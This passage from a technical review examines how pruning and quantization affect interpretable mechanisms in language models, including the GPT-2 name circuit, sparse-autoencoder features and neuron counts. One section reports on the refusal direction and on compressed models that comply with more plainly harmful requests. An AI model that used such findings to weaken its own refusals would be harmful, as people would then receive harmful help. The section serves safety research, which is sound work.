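Researchers can also take a mechanism that someone has mapped in the original model, compress the model, and check whether each part of the mechanism still performs its function. Unlike perplexity, this check can show which step of a computation failed. It requires a mechanism that researchers understand in detail, and the best-known example is the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small.

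### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Researchers call the name task indirect object identification. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. They fall into seven groups:

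- Previous-token heads record, at each token, which token came before it.
- Induction heads use that record to detect that "John" has occurred before, and duplicate-token heads detect the same thing directly.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this signal on and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.
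- Backup name movers take over when the ordinary name movers are missing.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, because setting heads to zero had given noisy results. The circuit leaves out the MLPs, but the task depends on them. Removing any one MLP except the first layer's did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

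### Twelve pruned versions of one model

Faumi and Sumanathilaka made 12 pruned models by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons. They removed either the parts with the smallest weights or parts chosen at random. To find the smallest, they measured the query weights of each head and the input weights of each neuron. They did not retrain any of the models.

Accuracy here is the share of 300 sentences in which the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The intact model scored 94.8% and had a perplexity of 11.5.

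| Parts removed | Accuracy, 30% | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 70% | Perplexity, 30% | Perplexity, 50% | Perplexity, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest heads | 51.4% | 45.7% | 47.9% | 23.4 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Random heads | 36.4% | 31.0% | 41.6% | 140.1 | 140.7 | 538 |
| Smallest neurons | 17.7% | 33.7% | 42.2% | 74.6 | 262 | 18,934 |
| Random neurons | 35.6% | 38.2% | 47.9% | 102.1 | 300 | 1,126 |

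Scores for the intact model differ between studies, so the figures in the table are comparable only with each other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured 99.3% on 100,000 sentences, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka calculated how much each head's output in the residual stream directly adds to the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". In the intact model, the name movers add 3.58, the backups add 0.43 and the negative name movers subtract 2.09.

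Removing the smallest heads deleted the end of the circuit. At 30% pruning, it removed 10 of the circuit's 26 heads and left the name movers with 9% of their contribution. At 50%, it removed all the name movers, including the negative and backup ones. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the remaining accuracy of 46–48% to computation outside the circuit, but guessing would explain it equally well. The 30% version had the lowest perplexity of all 12 pruned models, even though it could no longer do the task.

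Removing the smallest 30% of neurons left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below chance. The name movers' contribution changed from +3.58 to −1.10. One of them put 5% of its attention on the right name and 65% on the wrong one, "John", so it still copied a name, but usually the wrong one. The S-inhibition heads' contribution fell to about a fifth of its original value. This fits the map of the circuit, because without their signal little steers the name movers away from "John", which occurs twice.

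Removing heads at random also reversed the name movers' contribution, though more weakly, probably because it damaged earlier heads but left some name movers in place. Removing more of the smallest neurons weakened the preference for the wrong name and brought accuracy back up towards 50%, so a higher score on this task can mean a more damaged model.

The model with the reversed preference had better perplexity than the one with 30% of its heads removed at random. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that accuracy, like perplexity, obscures this kind of failure, but here it didn't, because the reversed model's 17.7% was the lowest accuracy of the 12. The circuit analysis helped find the cause by showing that the heads still worked and that the fault was in their inputs.

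### Which neurons caused the reversal

Faumi and Sumanathilaka blame the loss of large neurons that carry information about names and positions. But they describe their method as removing the smallest neurons, and if it did, another explanation is needed.

A possible alternative explanation is that the deletions were concentrated in an important layer. The magnitude rule ranked neurons across the whole model, so most of its deletions could have come from a few layers, while the random rule deleted the same share from each. Some evidence for this comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct the original model's activations. Near the start of the model, its relative error rose from 0.44 to 155.87 after removing the smallest 30% of neurons, but only to 0.69 after removing a random 30%. The first layer's MLP is also the only one the name task needs. Counting the deleted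 neurons in each layer would test this explanation, as would removing the smallest 30% within every layer.

The early layers scored well on a different measure, which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Their average similarity was 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. This measure ignores any shift that all tokens share, so the two results are compatible if the deleted neurons had been adding nearly the same vector at every token. If so, replacing each deleted neuron with its average output should repair much of the damage.

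### A second circuit, and the effect of retraining

Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the experiment on a circuit that compares numbers. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. MLPs do most of this computation. The intact model was right 94.0% of the time. Removing the smallest 30% of neurons reduced this to 0.2%, while removing the smallest 30% of heads reduced it only to 66.1%. Removing half the neurons reduced accuracy to zero under either rule. A general ranking of heads against neurons would be misleading, because heads matter more directly in the first circuit and neurons do in this one.

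These results come from one small model and one random seed, so each random control is a single draw. Engineers also delete individual weights more often than whole heads and neurons, and many retrain the model afterwards.

Retraining can greatly change the outcome. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, in steps of 20%. After each step they reset the surviving weights to values from early in training and trained again. They then counted the units that respond to a recognisable concept, such as a type of object or scene. The count stayed about the same until fewer than 17% of the weights remained, and began to fall at about the same point as accuracy.

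The number of interpretable units can stay stable even when individual units change roles. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. So only about 56% of these original units kept their role.

### Sparse autoencoder features after rounding

Researchers have mapped few circuits, but they can track thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

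f = σ(W_enc x + b)

x ≈ W_dec f + c

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the earlier example of superposition, three features shared two channels, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For the vector (−1, 1.74), a good SAE would give the second feature a strength of 2 and the others 0. People can often describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

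In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two original models, without retraining them, to versions of those models quantized by simple rounding without calibration data. For each feature active on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan calculated the correlation between its strengths in the original and quantized models on the same text. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9.

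| Bits | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Pythia-70M, change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving | Gemma-2-2B, change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At seven bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. In a second test, which gave the model more preceding text, perplexity also improved at six bits, where barely half the features survived.

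This result is hard to interpret because Gemma's perplexity was already 459 in the main test and 46 in the second before rounding. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports 17.7 for Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, on the same collection of text. Something in the Gemma set-up was probably wrong, and a model that predicts unusually badly may improve by accident when its weights change. In Pythia, perplexity rose at every step, and the rise was clear by six bits. The evidence that perplexity doesn't reflect feature damage is therefore weaker than the Gemma figures suggest.

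The survival threshold, a correlation of 0.9, is also strict. At six bits, every Gemma feature still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded the features without destroying them. For Pythia at six bits, lowering the threshold to 0.8 raises survival from 62% to 80%.

When Duan sorted Gemma's features by their highest strength, 5% of the weakest quarter survived at six bits, compared with 92% of the strongest quarter. We would expect this gap if rounding adds similar noise to every feature. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a feature whose own standard deviation is 1 has a correlation of 0.89 with its original values, while one with a standard deviation of 5 has a correlation of 0.995.

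Duan also pruned both models by magnitude until their perplexity roughly matched the six-bit versions', which required 16–18% sparsity. The ranking of features by damage was almost identical under pruning and rounding, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The two methods change the weights in very different ways, so the similarity suggests that a feature's vulnerability depends mainly on its own strength and much less on which weights changed.

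### Features after pruning

Borobia and colleagues trained a new SAE on each pruned model and counted how many of the original features had a close match. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of the weights removed, 67% of features had a match after Wanda and 52% after magnitude pruning. Wanda had the worse perplexity, at 822 compared with 333 for magnitude pruning, but both models were too damaged to be useful.

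Matching features between separately trained SAEs is risky because two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points shared only 1–4% of their features. Borobia and colleagues argue that the much higher survival rates they found after pruning must therefore reflect the model. But they used the same random seed for the original and pruned models, so the two SAEs may have started from the same values and stayed similar partly for that reason.

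A shared starting point could also explain their most surprising result, that rare features survive best. In Gemma 3 at 30% magnitude sparsity, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Training adjusts a feature only when it is active, so rare features would move least from where they began. But the effect may be partly real, because Duan also found more damage among frequent features using a single fixed SAE, which avoids this problem.

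Borobia and colleagues then removed features one at a time and found that removing those with good matches changed the model's predictions no more than removing those with poor matches. Their procedure also replaced the activation vector with the SAE's imperfect copy, and this replacement may have caused most of the measured change and hidden any difference between features.

### Counting neurons and following them

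*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) reports more reassuring results. Quantizing models with about 3 to 7 billion weights to four or eight bits did not drastically change the neurons examined in their first, middle and last blocks. For example, 23.4% of neurons in the first block of OPT-6.7B stayed inactive on every input, with or without quantization. The number of "salient" neurons, those that contribute most to an answer, changed more, rising from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and falling from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B at four bits.

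These results don't contradict Duan's, because the count can stay the same while individual neurons change roles. If neurons 1 to 100 are salient before rounding and neurons 101 to 200 are salient afterwards, the count is 100 both times. Duan followed each feature and would have detected such a change. The studies also used different models and rounding methods. Applying Duan's correlation to the neurons in Singh and Sajjad's models would show how much of the disagreement remains.

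The counts of inactive neurons were not very sensitive to changes in behaviour either. At four bits, Llama-2-7B lost 14 points of accuracy in detecting toxic comments, and at eight bits Phi-2 lost 17 points in judging film reviews, although neither model had many more inactive neurons.

In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang and colleagues used a count more closely tied to behaviour. For four types of fact that quantized models recalled less well, they found the 300 neurons that most raised the probability of the right answer. They took the smallest contribution among these as a threshold and counted how many neurons reached it after quantization. Fewer did, most clearly in the last layers. They conclude that quantization damages information stored there, but a lower probability for the right answer almost guarantees that some contributions have shrunk. The result helps show where the loss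 appears, but its cause could lie in earlier layers that feed those neurons.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* examines parts and features in two models that answer questions about images. The researchers used activation patching to rank the models' parts by importance before and after compression. The overlap between the original and compressed models' 25 most important parts was similar for Wanda at 50% sparsity (0.72 and 0.76) and four-bit rounding (0.76 and 0.80). For the 25 least important parts, the overlap was 0.56 and 0.44 after pruning but 0.16 and 0.12 after rounding.

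They then trained a type of SAE that describes the original and compressed models together. The average cosine similarity between shared feature directions was 0.10 and 0.47 after pruning, and 0.69 and 0.73 after rounding. The researchers conclude that pruning preserves circuits but rotates features, while quantization creates new circuits and leaves the shared features better aligned. The claim about new circuits is doubtful because the lists differ most among parts that hardly matter, whose order small errors can easily change. The claim about rotation is also tentative because they fitted thousands of features to about 470 examples.

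### The direction linked to refusal

Arditi et al. (2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Researchers estimate this direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, estimated it for compressed versions of two Llama chat models. A single direction still controlled refusal in every version they tested. Quantization barely changed the direction, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original model's. After pruning to 50% sparsity, the similarities ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

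Chhabra and Khalili believe this explains why earlier studies found quantized models safer than pruned ones. But their procedure chose the best layer and token position separately for each model, so some comparisons are between directions from different layers or token positions. The only pruned model whose direction came from the same layer and position as the original model's had the similarity of 0.90. Measuring every model at the original model's layer and token position would show how far the direction itself had moved.

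The size of the shift also predicted behaviour poorly. Two pruned versions of Llama 2 had nearly the same similarity, about 0.35 and 0.34. The version pruned with Wanda on examples of refusals complied with 17% of plainly harmful requests, close to the original's 16%, while the version pruned by magnitude complied with 60%.

A model can also keep the same direction and still behave differently. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models kept almost exactly the same direction but did clearly worse on safety tests. Kadadekar's audit found that several four-bit models, including some rounded with AWQ, refused much less often than the originals. AWQ had left the direction intact in Chhabra and Khalili's tests. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* attributes one such failure, in a four-bit Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, to a suppressed refusal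 direction, but a single example is weak support for that explanation. A model may keep the direction but activate it less strongly, which cosine similarity can't detect because it ignores length.

Refusal has also been hard to locate in particular parts of a model. The study of vision-language models used patching to find the 30 parts that seemed most important for refusal, but pruning only those parts reduced refusals no more than pruning random sets of 30.

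### Larger models

Engineers can use a circuit to find repairs that perplexity wouldn't reveal. In the GPT-2 model with the reversed preference, no attention heads are missing, so an engineer should start with the early neurons rather than try to restore heads. Engineers can also use the circuit to predict errors outside the test set, such as a preference for repeated names in other sentences.

An engineer can check only mechanisms that someone has already mapped, and mapping them in large models takes a lot of compute. According to *PAHQ* (2025), the compute needed for a standard automated search grows with the square of the number of parts. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads, about 36 times as many as GPT-2 small, so comparing every pair would take roughly 1,300 times as many tests, each on a far larger model. Each test would take less compute on a quantized copy, but according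 to *PAHQ*, uniform quantization disturbs the mechanisms the search is meant to find. The paper proposes varying the precision instead.

SAEs already exist for larger models, including a set from Google for the whole Gemma 2 family. Duan measured how closely features matched their originals, but did not test whether the model's behaviour still depended on them in the same way. As a next step, he proposes testing whether safety audits and steering methods that rely on these features still work after quantization.
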